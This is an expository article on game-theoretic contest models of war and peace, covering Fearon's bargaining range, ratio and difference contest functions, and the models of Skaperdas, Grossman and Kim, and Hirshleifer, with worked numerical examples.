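# Resource ratios, contest technology and peace: how economic models of conflict predict when two rivals coexist

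## Contest functions, resource ratios and war as a reasoned choice

A contest model of war is a mathematical description of two rivals, such as countries, tribes or armed bands, who spend resources on fighting. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with the other. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out when the rivals will coexist and when one of them does better by attacking. In several of the models, peace holds as long as the poorer side owns at least a certain share of the combined resources. That share depends on how strongly extra effort raises the chance of winning, what a war destroys and who can strike first.

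The American economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known contest formula to study lobbying, where firms spend money to win a favour from government, and Jack Hirshleifer and others later applied it to war. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) trace the field's basic idea, that people can live by taking as well as by producing, to a 1954 work by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, which other economists largely ignored.

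### Why a costly war is a puzzle

War destroys people, buildings and output, and both sides know this in advance. Whatever division of land or wealth a war ends in, they could have agreed on it beforehand and kept everything the fighting used up. The political scientist James Fearon asked why reasoning governments ever fight, given this, and his answer still frames the subject. Earlier writers had thought it enough to show that a government might expect to gain more from a war than it would lose. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objects that this leaves out the option of a deal, which should be better still.

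In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight. In general, if side A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides cA and cB, measured as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal. The result requires only that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the parties can divide the prize finely. Dislike of risk widens the range further.

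Fearon then considers what could prevent a deal within that range and identifies two mechanisms he thinks matter and a third he doubts.

The first reason rivals may fight instead of dividing the prize is private information. If both people in the example are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Governments can talk to each other, so such a disagreement can last only if they also have a reason to mislead. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own reformed army, but the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

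A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal to war but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins with probability 0.75, a surprise attack is worth 75 − 20 = $55. No split gives both people $55, so none holds unless a third party enforces it. Commitment problems can also cause preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one because it cannot rely on the rising state's promises about later behaviour. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to eliminate the range of workable deals. He finds it more plausible that they narrow it, as he thinks they did in 1914, and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

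Fearon doubts that states go to war because they cannot divide a prize such as the Spanish throne, the subject of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian war. He argues that states can usually add side payments or take turns, and notes that Mafia bosses have drawn lots for construction contracts. If such solutions fail, he looks for the cause in domestic politics.

The models that produce cut-offs mostly assume that both sides know everything relevant and that resources can be divided in any proportion, which leaves the commitment problem as the explanation for war.

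### From effort to the chance of winning

Fearon takes the probability p as given. A contest model derives it with a contest function, a formula that turns the two sides' fighting efforts into each side's probability of winning. More effort by one side must raise its own chance and lower its rival's. Effort can mean money, soldiers or weapons.

The most common choice is the ratio form. If side 1 puts in e1 and side 2 puts in e2, side 1 wins with probability

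e1^m / (e1^m + e2^m).

Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 2 million against 1 million. The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning for several values of m.

| Decisiveness m | Efforts 2 to 1 | Efforts 4 to 1 | Efforts 10 to 1 |
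|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss that effort cannot influence. As m grows without limit, the side that makes slightly more effort is certain to win, as in the combat equations of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester.

A modeller can also let one side fight better than the other by multiplying that side's effort term by λ, its weapon skill. With λ = 2 and equal efforts, the more skilful side wins two times in three.

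The difference form works on another principle. Here side 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(a(e2 − e1))),

an S-shaped logistic curve in which the steepness a plays the part that m plays in the ratio form. Only the gap between the two efforts counts. With a = 0.04, a side that commits 100 against 50 wins with probability 0.88, and so does one that commits 150 against 100. At 200 against 100 the chance is 0.98. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 0.67, 0.60 and 0.67 for the same three cases.

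Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued for the difference form partly because he thought that an army gains most from reinforcements when they lift it from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. The difference form's logistic curve is steepest at equality, while the ratio curve with m = 3 is steepest earlier, when a side has about 79% of its rival's effort and a one-in-three chance of winning. Hirshleifer cited the military historian Trevor Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, whose curves were steepest close to equality, with a small shift that Dupuy attributed to the better performance of German units. This is one historian's reconstruction of one war, so it does not settle much.

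His other argument is that a side that does not fight at all loses everything under the ratio form if its rival commits any force, while under the difference form it keeps some chance of winning, or some part of the prize. The difference form therefore fits the fact that conquerors rarely find and carry off everything. Hirshleifer suggested the ratio form for open battlefields with good information, and the difference form for places with refuges, poor information and victors who tire.

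### The case for the ratio form

Most of the literature has nevertheless kept the ratio form, partly because it is easy to calculate with. There are two better reasons. One is a set of axioms, general properties that a contest function might reasonably have, from which the formula follows. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, supplied the proof, and Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, restate the properties one by one:

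- Probability: the contestants' chances of winning add up to one.
- Marginal effects: more effort raises a contestant's own chance.
- Consistency: if only some of the contestants fight each other, their chances keep the same proportions as in the full contest.
- Independence: the chances within such a smaller contest do not depend on the efforts of those left out.
- Anonymity: contestants with equal efforts have equal chances.
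- Homogeneity: multiplying everybody's effort by the same number changes nothing.

A contest function has all six properties if and only if it is the ratio form, with some positive exponent m. Without anonymity, the sides can differ in weapon skill. In *Contest success functions*, which extends Skaperdas's note of the same title, Riis and Clark (1997) showed that the remaining properties then yield the weighted version, in which each side's effort term has its own multiplier. The difference form follows when the chances of winning stay the same after everyone adds an equal amount of effort, rather than after everyone multiplies their effort by the same factor.

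Consistency and independence compare a full contest with a smaller one inside it, so they restrict the formula only when there are at least three contestants. With only two rivals, any suitably symmetric function that rises with the ratio of efforts would meet all six conditions. The argument for the exponent formula is that the same rule should still work when a third party joins. Homogeneity is an empirical assumption, and Hirshleifer's examples give reason to doubt it in some wars.

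The other reason for using the ratio form comes from a model of luck. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, supposes that each side's performance in battle is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and that the side with the better performance wins. If the shocks follow an inverse exponential distribution, the probability of winning takes exactly the ratio form. Under this distribution, the probability that a shock is smaller than z is exp(−αz^(−m)), where α is a scale factor. Side 1 wins when side 2's shock is smaller than r times its own, where r = e1/e2. For a given value z of side 1's shock, this has probability exp(−α(rz)^(−m)). Averaging over z and substituting u = z^(−m) gives the integral of α·exp(−αu(1 + r^(−m))) for u from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + r^(−m)), the ratio form.

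The exponent m therefore measures noise, and chance matters a great deal in battle when m is low. At m = 1, a shock at the 90th percentile is about 22 times as large as one at the 10th. At m = 2 it is less than 5 times as large, and at m = 0.5 nearly 480 times. In *Contest Functions*, a survey of these derivations, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya add that for three or more contestants the inverse exponential is the only distribution of independent shocks that gives the ratio form. The difference form has a matching derivation, in which chance adds to effort instead of multiplying it. Choosing between the two formulas can therefore be seen as deciding whether luck scales with the size of an army or is about as large for small armies as for big ones.

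### How a ratio becomes a threshold

Take the simplest case. Each side's strength is everything it owns, and the poorer side has a share s of the combined resources, which corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s) to its rival. Under the ratio form it wins with probability

p(s) = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m).

The winner takes whatever is left after the war destroys a fraction d of the combined total. As a share of that total, war is worth (1 − d)·p(s) to the poorer side and peace is worth s. The comparison depends only on s, m and d, not on total wealth. If both countries become ten times richer, each country's chance of winning stays the same, and so does the share it would give up by going to war, because the prize and the damage both grow tenfold. The cut-off is the value of s at which (1 − d)·p(s) = s.

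Suppose m = 0.5 and the war would destroy a quarter of everything. A side with 20% of the resources wins one time in three, so war is worth 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25 to it. That is more than the 0.20 it already has, so it attacks. If the poorer side's share is above about 0.29, neither side gains from fighting.

When the exponent m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, so any destruction makes war a loss for both. When m is above 1, the richer side is the one that may gain from attacking. If m = 2 and war destroys a tenth of the resources, a side with 60% of them wins with probability 0.69. Its expected share of the original total after a war is 0.62, which is more than it already has, so it attacks. Under these conditions, a side gains from war at any share between about 0.56 and 0.89. Above 0.89, the poorer side has too little left to make up for the damage. De Miguel-Arribas,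 Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, call a contest rich-rewarding when the exponent is 1 or more and poor-rewarding when it is below 1.

The first of these cases also shows the commitment problem. War is worth 0.25 to the poorer side, so the richer side might give it 5% of the total to raise its share to 0.25. But the extra resources also make the poorer side stronger. With a quarter of the resources it wins with probability 0.37 and values war at 0.27, so it still attacks, since no court can enforce a promise not to. The richer side has to keep giving until its rival's share reaches the cut-off of 0.29. Doing so is well worth it, because the richer side keeps 0.71, while war would have been worth only 0.50 to it. Resources given in this way, before the choice between war and peace and with no enforceable promise in return, are called a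 transfer. *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) builds its model on such transfers.

These results assume that the cost of war scales with the countries' total resources. If war instead costs each side a fixed amount, say 10 units, total resources also matter. With the same m = 0.5 and 20% share, the poorer side owns 10 of 50 total units and expects 50/3 − 10 = 6.7 from war, so it stays at peace. If the total is 100 units, it owns 20 and expects 100/3 − 10 = 23.3, so it attacks. Growth turns peace into war even though the ratio between the two countries is unchanged, because the fixed cost shrinks relative to the prize. A fixed cost might be the outrage of allies or the loss of a trading partner.

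Absolute size also matters when the prize lies outside the two countries. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a dispute over an external resource of fixed value, with m = 1 and equal skill. Each nation wants to spend a quarter of the prize's value on the fight. A nation that owns 20 units spends 15 on a prize of 60. If the prize is 100 and the rival is richer, it wants to spend 25 but can spend only the 20 it owns. Economists call such a nation constrained. Whether a nation is constrained depends on its wealth relative to the prize. When the prize is the two nations' own combined wealth, as in the companion lecture *War Over an Internal Prize. Conditions for Peace*, the prize grows with the countries, so only the ratio of their wealth matters.

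Under the difference form, the cut-off also depends on more than the resource ratio, even if costs scale with resources. Doubling two unequal armies doubles the gap between them, which changes the odds of winning. The cut-off depends on the ratio alone only if the contest function has the ratio form and costs are proportional to resources.

### Unarmed and armed peace

Peace can mean two things in this literature. In an unarmed peace, neither side arms and each keeps what it has. In an armed peace, both sides arm but neither attacks, and the arms either deter an attack or determine how the two divide what they dispute.

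Unarmed peace is hard to reach under the ratio form if arms are the only claim on the disputed resource. When neither side is armed, either could take everything with a single rifle, so each has a reason to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate the outcome when two equal rivals contest a fixed amount. If the amount is 100 and m = 1, each spends 25 on arms and ends up with 25 on average, whereas an agreement not to arm would have left each with 50. With m = 0.5, each spends 12.5 and ends up with 37.5, because arms have less effect on the outcome and are less worth buying.

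Under the difference form, the first unit of arms brings only a small advantage. Hirshleifer's example has a prize of 100 and a steepness of 0.04. When neither side is armed, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about 0.01. That gain is worth 1 unit, the same as the effort used, so neither side benefits from arming and peace is stable. A larger prize or a steeper curve would make arming worthwhile. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none, keeping a 7% share.

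Unarmed peace is also possible under the ratio form if the two sides first choose between war and peace and arm only if one of them chooses war. Each side's property is then safe until someone attacks, and neither side can use a single rifle to defeat an unarmed rival. The threshold calculation above assumed this order. Whether the assumption fits a given pair of rivals depends on how much warning an attack gives.

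Armed peace needs no such assumption, but it takes a lot of resources. In another model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, two identical countries divide their resources between arms and useful goods, then either fight over all the goods or share them in proportion to their chances of winning. Suppose each owns 100 units and m = 1. Each puts 50 into arms, which leaves 100 units of goods between them. If a war would destroy a fifth of the goods, fighting is worth 40 to each country and sharing is worth 50, so they share. Each still arms as heavily as it would for war, because a country that cut back would get a smaller share of the goods. The settlement saves each country 10 units, far less than the 50 it puts into arms.

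## Skaperdas's model: peace without arms when weapons are weak

Hirshleifer's two rivals stay at peace over a fixed prize of 100 because the first unit of arms would gain either of them no more than it uses up. In many conflicts, though, the prize is what people grow or make, and arming takes effort away from producing it. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, asked when two sides in this position would both stay unarmed.

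In Skaperdas's model, each of two agents owns one unit of a resource that nobody can take away, such as its own labour, and splits it between useful work and arms. Their work produces a joint output with constant returns to scale, so doubling both agents' work doubles the output. A contest function turns their arms into each agent's chance of winning. Either the winner takes the whole output, or the two avoid a fight and divide it in proportion to their chances. Each agent gets the same amount on average either way, because the model leaves out destruction and risk aversion. The agents therefore choose only whether and how much to arm, whereas in some later models they also choose between war and peace.

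Skaperdas left the contest function general. He assumed that the first unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by a finite amount, and that extra arms bring increasing gains to a side that is behind and diminishing gains to one that is ahead.

### The condition for no arms

If neither agent has arms, each expects half of the output. Suppose agent 1 moves a little of its resource from work to arms. Its chance of winning rises at some rate g, which is worth g times the total output C. The output falls by agent 1's marginal product C1, the amount that one more unit of its work would add, but agent 1 would have received only half of that. Arming does not pay if

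g × C ≤ C1 / 2.

With constant returns and one full unit of work from each agent, C equals C1 + C2. The condition then becomes C1 / (C1 + C2) ≥ 2g, and the same must hold for agent 2. Putting the two together gives

2g / (1 − 2g) ≤ C1 / C2 ≤ (1 − 2g) / 2g,

which is the condition that Moraiz (2000), in *Political Economy Models of Conflict*, reports from Skaperdas's article. If g is 0.1, the agents stay unarmed as long as neither is more than four times as productive as the other. At g = 0.2 the limit is one and a half times. At g = 0.25 only equally productive agents stay unarmed, and if g is any higher nobody does. Under the difference form g is a quarter of the steepness a.

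Even under unarmed peace, the more productive side in this model gives up part of what it made, because all output goes into a common pool and each side takes half.

### Three outcomes

Skaperdas found three possible equilibria: no one arms, one side arms, or both do. A small example can produce all three. Each side divides 10 units between work and arms, and the contest has the difference form. Each unit of work adds 3 goods to the pool if side 1 does it and 1 good if side 2 does. (Skaperdas's production function has diminishing returns to each side's work, but a sum is easier to calculate.) When both work full time, the pool is 40 goods and each side expects half. The first unit of arms then gains either side 10a goods, where a is the steepness of the contest, but the lost work reduces side 1's expected winnings by 1.5 goods and side 2's by 0.5. The table gives the equilibrium for three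 values of a.

| Steepness a | Side 1's arms | Side 2's arms | Goods in the pool | Side 1 receives | Side 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.9 | 32.1 | 10.0 | 22.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

At a = 0.04, the first unit of arms would gain either side 0.4, less than the output either would lose by making it, so neither arms. At a = 0.1, the gain is 1, which exceeds side 2's loss of 0.5 but not side 1's loss of 1.5. Only side 2 arms, and side 1 does better by continuing to work and accepting a 31% share than by diverting time to weapons. At a = 0.2, both sides arm, and both end up with less than when neither was armed.

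Caruso writes in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* that neither side arms if weapons are weak and the two sides' marginal products are similar. If weapons are fairly weak but the products differ a lot, only the less productive side arms. If weapons are effective and the products are not too far apart, both sides arm. When only one side arms, there may never be a battle, and from outside the arrangement would look peaceful, with the unarmed party working and the armed one collecting. Caruso quotes Skaperdas's remark that "cooperation itself can be consistent with domination of one party over another".

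### Why the more productive side can end up weaker

In all three rows of the table, side 1 makes most of the goods but never receives more than half. If property were secure, it would have 30 and side 2 would have 10. Side 1 does worse than this because it gives up three goods to make a unit of weapons, while side 2 gives up only one, and the unit adds the same strength to either side. Side 2 therefore keeps adding weapons after side 1 has stopped.

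The effect is milder with the ratio form. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if both sides arm without exhausting their resources, the less productive side has (b1/b2)^(1/(m+1)) times as many arms as the other, where b1 and b2 are the goods each side makes per unit of work. With m = 1 and the same two sides, side 1 has 4.2 units of arms and side 2 has 7.3. The pool is again 20, of which side 1 receives 7.3 and side 2 receives 12.7.

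Side 1 may not gain from becoming more productive. If its yield rises from 3 goods to 3.5 in the last row of the table, the pool grows from 20 to 22.5, but side 1 still receives 5 and side 2 gets the whole increase. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) mentions work by the economist Francisco González, who found conditions under which a country would consume less after adopting a better technology and would therefore refuse it even as a gift. González thinks this helps to explain why some societies were slow to adopt better methods or rejected them.

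Skaperdas also points to the marcher states and tribal federations, many of them from Central Asia, that conquered richer settled societies from the Roman empires to China. The Arab historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on such conquests, in which the conquerors grow soft and fall to the next wave. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the invaders were also exceptionally good at fighting, and that skill would explain the conquests even if arms had cost both sides the same.

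Skaperdas warns that with more general production functions the less productive side need not be the stronger one, although a rise in a side's productivity still tends to reduce its power. In his simple model, initial wealth also has almost no effect on power. Under the ratio form, when both sides still do some useful work, the ratio of their arms depends only on their productivities and on m. But if the sides dislike risk, or make different goods that people need together, the side with more resources usually has more power.

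### Size, not ratio

To isolate the effect of wealth, let both sides be equally productive, with one good from each unit of work, and let them own R1 and R2. The contest has the difference form. Starting from no arms, the first unit raises a side's chance of winning by a/4, which is worth a(R1 + R2)/4. It reduces the pool by one good, of which the side would have received half. So arming does not pay if

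a(R1 + R2) ≤ 2.

With a = 0.1, the two sides stay unarmed as long as they own no more than 20 units between them. Holdings of 12 and 4 are peaceful, and each side receives 8. Holdings of 24 and 8 are in the same 3 to 1 ratio, but each side puts 6 units into arms, which cuts the pool from 32 to 20 and each side's share from 16 to 10. Whether they arm depends on the total and not on how it is divided, so holdings of 15 and 1 are as peaceful as 8 and 8.

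At first, growth beyond the cut-off doesn't increase useful output, which stays at 20 (2/a in general). All resources above that go into weapons until the poorer side has committed everything it has. When the two sides have 48 and 16 units, the poorer side puts all 16 into weapons and the richer side puts in about 21, so useful output rises to about 27.

This is because the gain from the first weapon grows with the pool, while the loss from making it stays at half a good. The ratio form has no such cut-off. With m = 1, doubling the holdings from 12 and 4 to 24 and 8 doubles each side's arms from 4 units to 8.

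Hirshleifer's model, in which the prize V is fixed, has a similar condition for peace, aV ≤ 4, but it allows a prize twice as large as the joint output that Skaperdas's condition allows. Someone who arms for a fixed prize loses all the resources spent on arms, while a producer who arms instead of working loses only half of the forgone output, because the rival would have had the other half. At a = 0.04, no one arms for a fixed prize of up to 100, but two producers start to arm when their joint output passes 50.

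All this assumes that a stays constant as the two sides grow. If luck in battle grows in proportion to their size, a falls as they get richer and the threshold rises with their wealth. The result that growth ends the peace therefore depends on the assumption that a lead of 10 soldiers matters as much between large countries as between villages.

### The objection to the ratio form

Hirshleifer considered the ratio form's treatment of peace a crucial flaw. The smallest effort defeats an unarmed rival, so mutual disarmament is never an equilibrium of the plain contest, whatever the value of m and however small the prize.

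One-sided submission is impossible too. A side that faces an unarmed rival needs almost no arms to win, so it would cut its own to almost nothing. The rival could then win by arming slightly more, so it would not stay unarmed. Hirshleifer objects that both outcomes do occur in the world.

The difference form allows both, although submission needs a large gap between the two sides. With a = 0.04, a side that values the prize at 100 gives up against one that values it at 400. If it valued the prize at 200 instead, it would get 13 from giving up, but committing about 110 units against its rival's 66 would give it a 0.85 probability of winning and an expected 61 after costs. It would therefore not submit, and Hirshleifer finds that the only equilibria then involve mixed strategies, in which at least one side chooses its effort at random.

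The objection concerns what the ratio form implies at zero effort, which is easy to fix. The unarmed outcome can arise in any contest where the first weapon brings a finite gain, not only in the difference form to which Caruso ties it. Suppose each side has some latent strength c from its terrain, its numbers or its police, so that side 1 wins with probability (c + e1)/(2c + e1 + e2). The first unit of arms then raises its chance by 1/(4c), and two equally productive sides stay unarmed if R1 + R2 ≤ 2c. If c is fixed, this is another limit on absolute size. If c grows in proportion to the countries' resources, so that a richer population is also harder to overrun, the condition no longer depends on size and the two can grow without arming.

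### Weapons that only attack and walls that only defend

In the models so far, the same arms serve to take and to protect. Grossman and Kim (1995) separated the two in *Swords or Plowshares?* Their agents divide resources among production, offensive weapons and fortifications. Their central question is when a nonaggressive equilibrium exists, in which nobody makes offensive weapons and every claim to property is fully secure. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe Grossman and Kim's contest function as the ratio form with different weights for attacker and defender. Although the ratio form rules out disarmament, peace is possible because a fortified side does not lose everything to an opponent's first weapon. Both sides still spend resources on defence in this peace.

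The case of one owner and one possible raider shows how the effectiveness of offence enters. The owner has 100 units and first puts h of them into fortifications, which leaves 100 − h for making goods. The raider then chooses z units of offensive weapons, each of which offsets θ units of fortification, so the owner keeps a fraction h/(h + θz) of the goods. A fraction d of whatever the raider seizes is destroyed, and each weapon costs the raider one good. The first weapon brings in (1 − d)θ(100 − h)/h goods, so the raider stays at home if

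h ≥ (1 − d)θ(100 − h).

With d = 0.2 and θ = 0.25 this takes 17 units of fortification. With θ = 1 it takes 44.

The owner will not always want to pay for that. Below the deterrent level, when the raider chooses its best response, the owner keeps the square root of h(100 − h)/((1 − d)θ), which rises with h until half of the resources are in walls. Deterrence takes half or less exactly when

(1 − d)θ ≤ 1.

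If offence is more effective than this, the owner stops at 50 and accepts some raiding. For example, at θ = 2 the owner keeps 79% of the 50 units of goods.

So far the raider has been able to make as many weapons as it wanted. A poor raider can do only limited damage, but deterring it takes as much fortification as deterring a rich one. Suppose θ = 1, the owner has 100 units and the raider has 5. Full deterrence leaves the owner with 56 units, while fortifying with 18 and accepting the raids leaves 64, so the owner accepts them. The owner's property is fully secure only if the raider has at least about 9 units, or 8% of the combined resources, and that share is the same at any scale. *Predation and Accumulation* has a similar result for two dynasties that hand down their wealth. If the predator dynasty is much poorer than its prey, the prey tolerates predation. Over the generations the prey's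 property becomes less secure and its capital grows more slowly, while the predators' inheritance increases.

Grossman and Kim take the destroyed fraction d as given. According to *The Costs of Conflict*, this is unrealistic because a fistfight would then destroy as much as a battle with tanks and missiles. The assumption also makes peace look somewhat easier to sustain. If a very small raid destroys hardly anything, the first weapon gains the full θ(100 − h)/h, and the condition for deterrence tightens to θ ≤ 1.

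*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. It finds that welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, because a light burden of arms is then enough to deter attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, welfare first falls and later rises again. Grossman asks why even peaceful settlements of territorial disputes rarely leave a border unfortified. He starts from the premise that a settlement must offer each state more than war would, and that each state must be able to believe the other's promise not to attack.

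## Hirshleifer's model: coexistence that fails when fighting is too decisive

In Skaperdas's model, a side can lose what its labour produces but not the labour itself. In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), rivals fight over the means of production, such as land or hunting grounds. Each side keeps what it produces, but how much land it can use depends on how it fares in the fighting. A side that wins land can support a larger army, and may then win more. Whether the rivals can coexist depends on how strong this feedback is.

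Hirshleifer uses "anarchy" to mean a situation in which no higher authority regulates the contenders. In *Anarchy and its breakdown*, a book-chapter version of the same work, Hirshleifer (2009) lists international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners against claim jumpers, and animals that defend territories. These situations can settle into a lasting division, which holds because every contender keeps up its fighting effort. Coexistence in this model therefore resembles an armed peace that continues to use up both sides' resources.

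### How winnings feed the next fight

Two sides share a fixed stock of resources, of which they hold R1 and R2. Side 1 puts a fraction f1 of its holdings into fighting and the rest into production, and side 2 does the same with f2. These fractions are the fighting intensities. The contest has the ratio form, and its result is a division of the resources:

R1/R2 = (f1R1 / f2R2)^m.

Holdings appear on both sides of the equation, because they pay for the fighting that determines them. Collecting them on the left gives

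R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m)).

The exponent m/(1−m) is larger than m, and it grows quickly as m approaches 1. If side 1 fights with 1.5 times the intensity of side 2, it ends up with 1.5 times side 2's holdings at m = 0.5, five times at m = 0.8 and 38 times at m = 0.9.

The formula gives an equilibrium division, but the two sides may never reach it. To see whether they do, suppose that each side uses its holdings from one round to fight for its holdings in the next. With equal intensities, the ratio of holdings in each round is the previous ratio raised to the power m. The table follows two sides whose holdings start at 2 to 1.

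| Decisiveness m | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.76 | 10.4 |

When m is below 1, a lead in resources shrinks with each division. At m = 0.5, for example, a lead of 100 to 1 falls to 10 to 1 and then to about 3 to 1. When m is above 1, every lead grows until one side has almost everything. When m is exactly 1, the starting ratio persists if both sides fight with equal intensity, but if one side fights 10% harder, the ratio rises by 10% in its favor every round.

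The cut-off is a value of m and does not depend on the poorer side's share of the resources. Above it, a transfer of resources from the richer side cannot preserve the balance. Suppose m is 1.5 and the richer side gives away resources until its lead is only 10%. If the two then fight with equal intensity, the lead grows back to more than 2 to 1 within five rounds.

### What the balance costs

Each side chooses its intensity with the final division in mind. Fighting harder wins more resources but leaves a smaller fraction of them for production. If every unit used in production yields one good, side 1's income is (1 − f1)R1, and it is highest when

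f1/(1 − f1) = (m/(1−m)) × R2/(R1 + R2).

When the two sides are equally able, each holds half and f = m/(2 − m). The table shows the outcome when they share 100 units, so each would have an income of 50 if neither fought.

| Decisiveness m | Share of resources spent on fighting | Income of each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 42.9 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 16.7 |
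| 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 |

As m approaches 1, fighting takes up all resources and income falls to zero. The breakdown at m = 1 therefore follows a long decline in which the two sides still hold equal amounts but have less and less to live on.

### A minimum for survival

Hirshleifer's other condition for coexistence is that each contender's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the example with 100 units, if each side needs an income of 20, the balance fails once m exceeds 0.75. If each needs 30, it fails once m exceeds 0.57. Unlike the condition on m, this one depends on total wealth. With 200 units, two sides that each need 20 can coexist up to m = 0.89. Growth therefore makes this balance easier to sustain, whereas under the difference form in Skaperdas's model it gave unarmed sides a reason to arm. No amount of wealth helps once m is above 1.

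The minimum income also limits how many contenders can coexist. When N equally able contenders share 100 units, each earns 100(1 − m)/(N − m). If each needs 10, five can coexist at m = 0.5 but only two at m = 0.8.

A difference in skill can push one side below the minimum income for survival when two equally skilled sides would both survive. Suppose m is 0.5 and side 1 has weapon skill λ = 2. If both fought with equal intensity, side 1 would hold four times as much as side 2. Side 2 responds by putting 41% of its resources into fighting, while side 1 puts in 23%. The holdings settle at about 70 and 30, which leaves incomes of 53 and 18. If a side needs an income of 20 to survive, side 2 does not survive, although two equally skilled sides would have had 33 each.

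### What replaces coexistence

Hirshleifer expected anarchy to break down in one of two ways. One is a shift to a more organised system such as hierarchy. This follows naturally when m is above 1, because one side ends up with nearly all the resources and nobody is left to oppose its rule.

Hirshleifer distinguishes a stable division of territory from what he calls amorphy, or formlessness, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. He gives the example of the open sea, where food moves around so much that fish don't defend territories and instead eat what they find as they travel. People ordinarily call both conditions "anarchy", but biologists distinguish between them.

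Hirshleifer knew that all parties would gain from settling peacefully, but argued that under anarchy no authority could enforce a settlement. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, replies that this leaves out a third possibility, in which people without a government enforce peace among themselves. Because fighting leaves people worse off than settling, they have reason to agree on rules and submit to arbitrators. In medieval Europe, merchants ran their own courts. When one wholesaler sold herring based on a three-barrel sample and the rest contained sticklebacks and rotten fish, he made good the loss because other merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him. Dowd also cites historians who found the nineteenth-century American West more orderly than its legend, with private agencies protecting property and settling disputes.

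Dowd agrees with Hirshleifer that violent orders tend to be fragile, but disagrees about how common peaceful ones are. The merchant courts worked because a cheat needed to trade with many other people, who could all refuse and lose little by it. Two rivals over one territory have no such group of trading partners to restrain them, and if fighting is decisive, the winner does not need the loser's goodwill afterwards. Dowd's objection is therefore stronger for communities of traders than for a pair of hostile states.

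### The paradox of power

Below the threshold, the poorer side catches up with the richer one. Hirshleifer had already found a related effect in a model where neither side can capture the other's resources. In *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991), he asked why poorer or smaller contenders often gain on richer ones, when one might expect the strong to grow stronger. He answered that these contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle.

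Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the model's equations. The model has the same set-up as Skaperdas's with the ratio form, so two sides whose work is equally productive and interchangeable want the same quantity of arms, which is a much larger fraction of the poorer side's resources. Both sides want more arms as m rises, until the poorer side is constrained by its resources.

The table shows the outcome when one side has 80 units and the other 20, and each unit of work yields one good.

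| Decisiveness m | Poorer side's arms | Richer side's arms | Poorer side's income | Richer side's income | Poorer side's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 30.6 | 45% |
| 2 | 20 | 30.3 | 15.1 | 34.6 | 30% |
| 3 | 20 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 38.6 | 21% |
| 4 | 20 | 30.6 | 7.6 | 41.8 | 15% |

The poorer side owns 20% of the resources but receives more than 20% of the income until m is somewhat above 3. Beyond that point the richer side gains relatively, the exception Hirshleifer allowed for when conflict is decisive enough. The poorer side's gain at lower m is also only relative. At m = 2 it receives 15 goods, fewer than the 20 it could have made by itself with secure property.

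The exception starts at a much higher m than the breakdown in the 1995 model because resources are secure here. The richer side cannot use what it wins to strengthen itself for a later fight, so its advantage does not grow from one fight to the next.

The paradox also weakens when the two sides' work is complementary, because the richer side then arms more than its rival, as in Skaperdas's model. But the effect can be small: in Heley's formula for joint income, with the index of complementarity at 2 and m = 1, a side that does 16 times as much productive work as its rival has only twice as many arms.

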